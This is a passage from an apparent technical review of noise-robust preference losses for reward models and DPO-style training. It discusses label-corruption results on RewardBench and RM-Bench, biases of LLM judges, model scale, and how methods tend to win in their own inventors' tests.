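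| Corruption of the labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| All labels moved by one level | 84.6% | 64.7% |
| 25% replaced at random | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% replaced at random | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% replaced at random | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% replaced at random | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference, so the small change in accuracy is unsurprising. With random replacement, three of the seven levels express the opposite preference for any label that isn't a tie, so replacing 50% of the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. The drop in accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7% is therefore the effect of reversing a little over 20% of the preferences.

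The noise test uses only one loss, so it can't show whether that loss is more robust than the logistic loss. The paper does compare the two on the original labels. On RewardBench, the logistic model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average reward gap of 3.8, and the seven-point model ranked 282 wrongly, with an average gap of 0.5. Smaller mistakes would help a policy optimised with a fixed β, but each model's gaps are in its own units, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The seven-point loss includes a penalty that keeps its thresholds small, which may shrink all of that model's gaps, including those on correctly ranked pairs.

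### Flips, judges and baselines

Nearly all of these experiments add noise by flipping labels uniformly at random, the kind of error that symmetric losses and corrections with a single error rate handle best. Real annotators make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others, and corrections with a single rate did little against such errors in the test by Xu and colleagues. Only the results without added flips reflect real errors, and differences in tuning affect those results most.

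Most of the policies and reward models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 12 billion, which is small by current standards. A larger model might memorise more wrong labels, or it might detect them more easily because it is better at distinguishing good replies from bad ones. These two effects would change the value of a robust loss in opposite directions.

All of the judges are models too. Random mistakes by a judge can only shrink the measured difference between policies. If the judge picks the wrong text 20% of the time, a true lead of 5 points appears as one of 3. A consistent bias is worse because it can create a false lead. Judges tend to favour long replies, and Nishimori and colleagues do not report how long each policy's replies were. They also asked GPT-4o-mini only which reply was more helpful, although HH includes comparisons that reward harmlessness.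 A policy that had learned to refuse dangerous requests could therefore lose points for refusing.

Each group's method also tends to come first in the group's own tests. Nishimori and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss had the best overall record in their comparison, Fujisawa and colleagues found the same for Hölder-DPO, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same for the mixture loss. RE-PO likewise beat Hölder-DPO in the tests by Cao and colleagues. This can happen without any impropriety, since people usually know best how to tune the method they invented.

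Robust DPO's performance relative to DPO depends heavily on the set-up. It clearly beat DPO in its inventors' tests, matched it in tests by Nishimori and colleagues, and did slightly worse on OASST1. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues with Llama-3.2-3B, it beat DPO by an average of 13 points. The loss has the same formula in principle each time, so most of this variation must come from the data, tuning and implementation.

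The test closest to standard RLHF would fit reward models separately, train policies against them with reinforcement learning, and compare the resulting policies. Chowdhury and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their film-review test, but only with GPT-2-large. Best-of-n tests on larger models cannot replace it because they do not take into account the size of the reward gaps.
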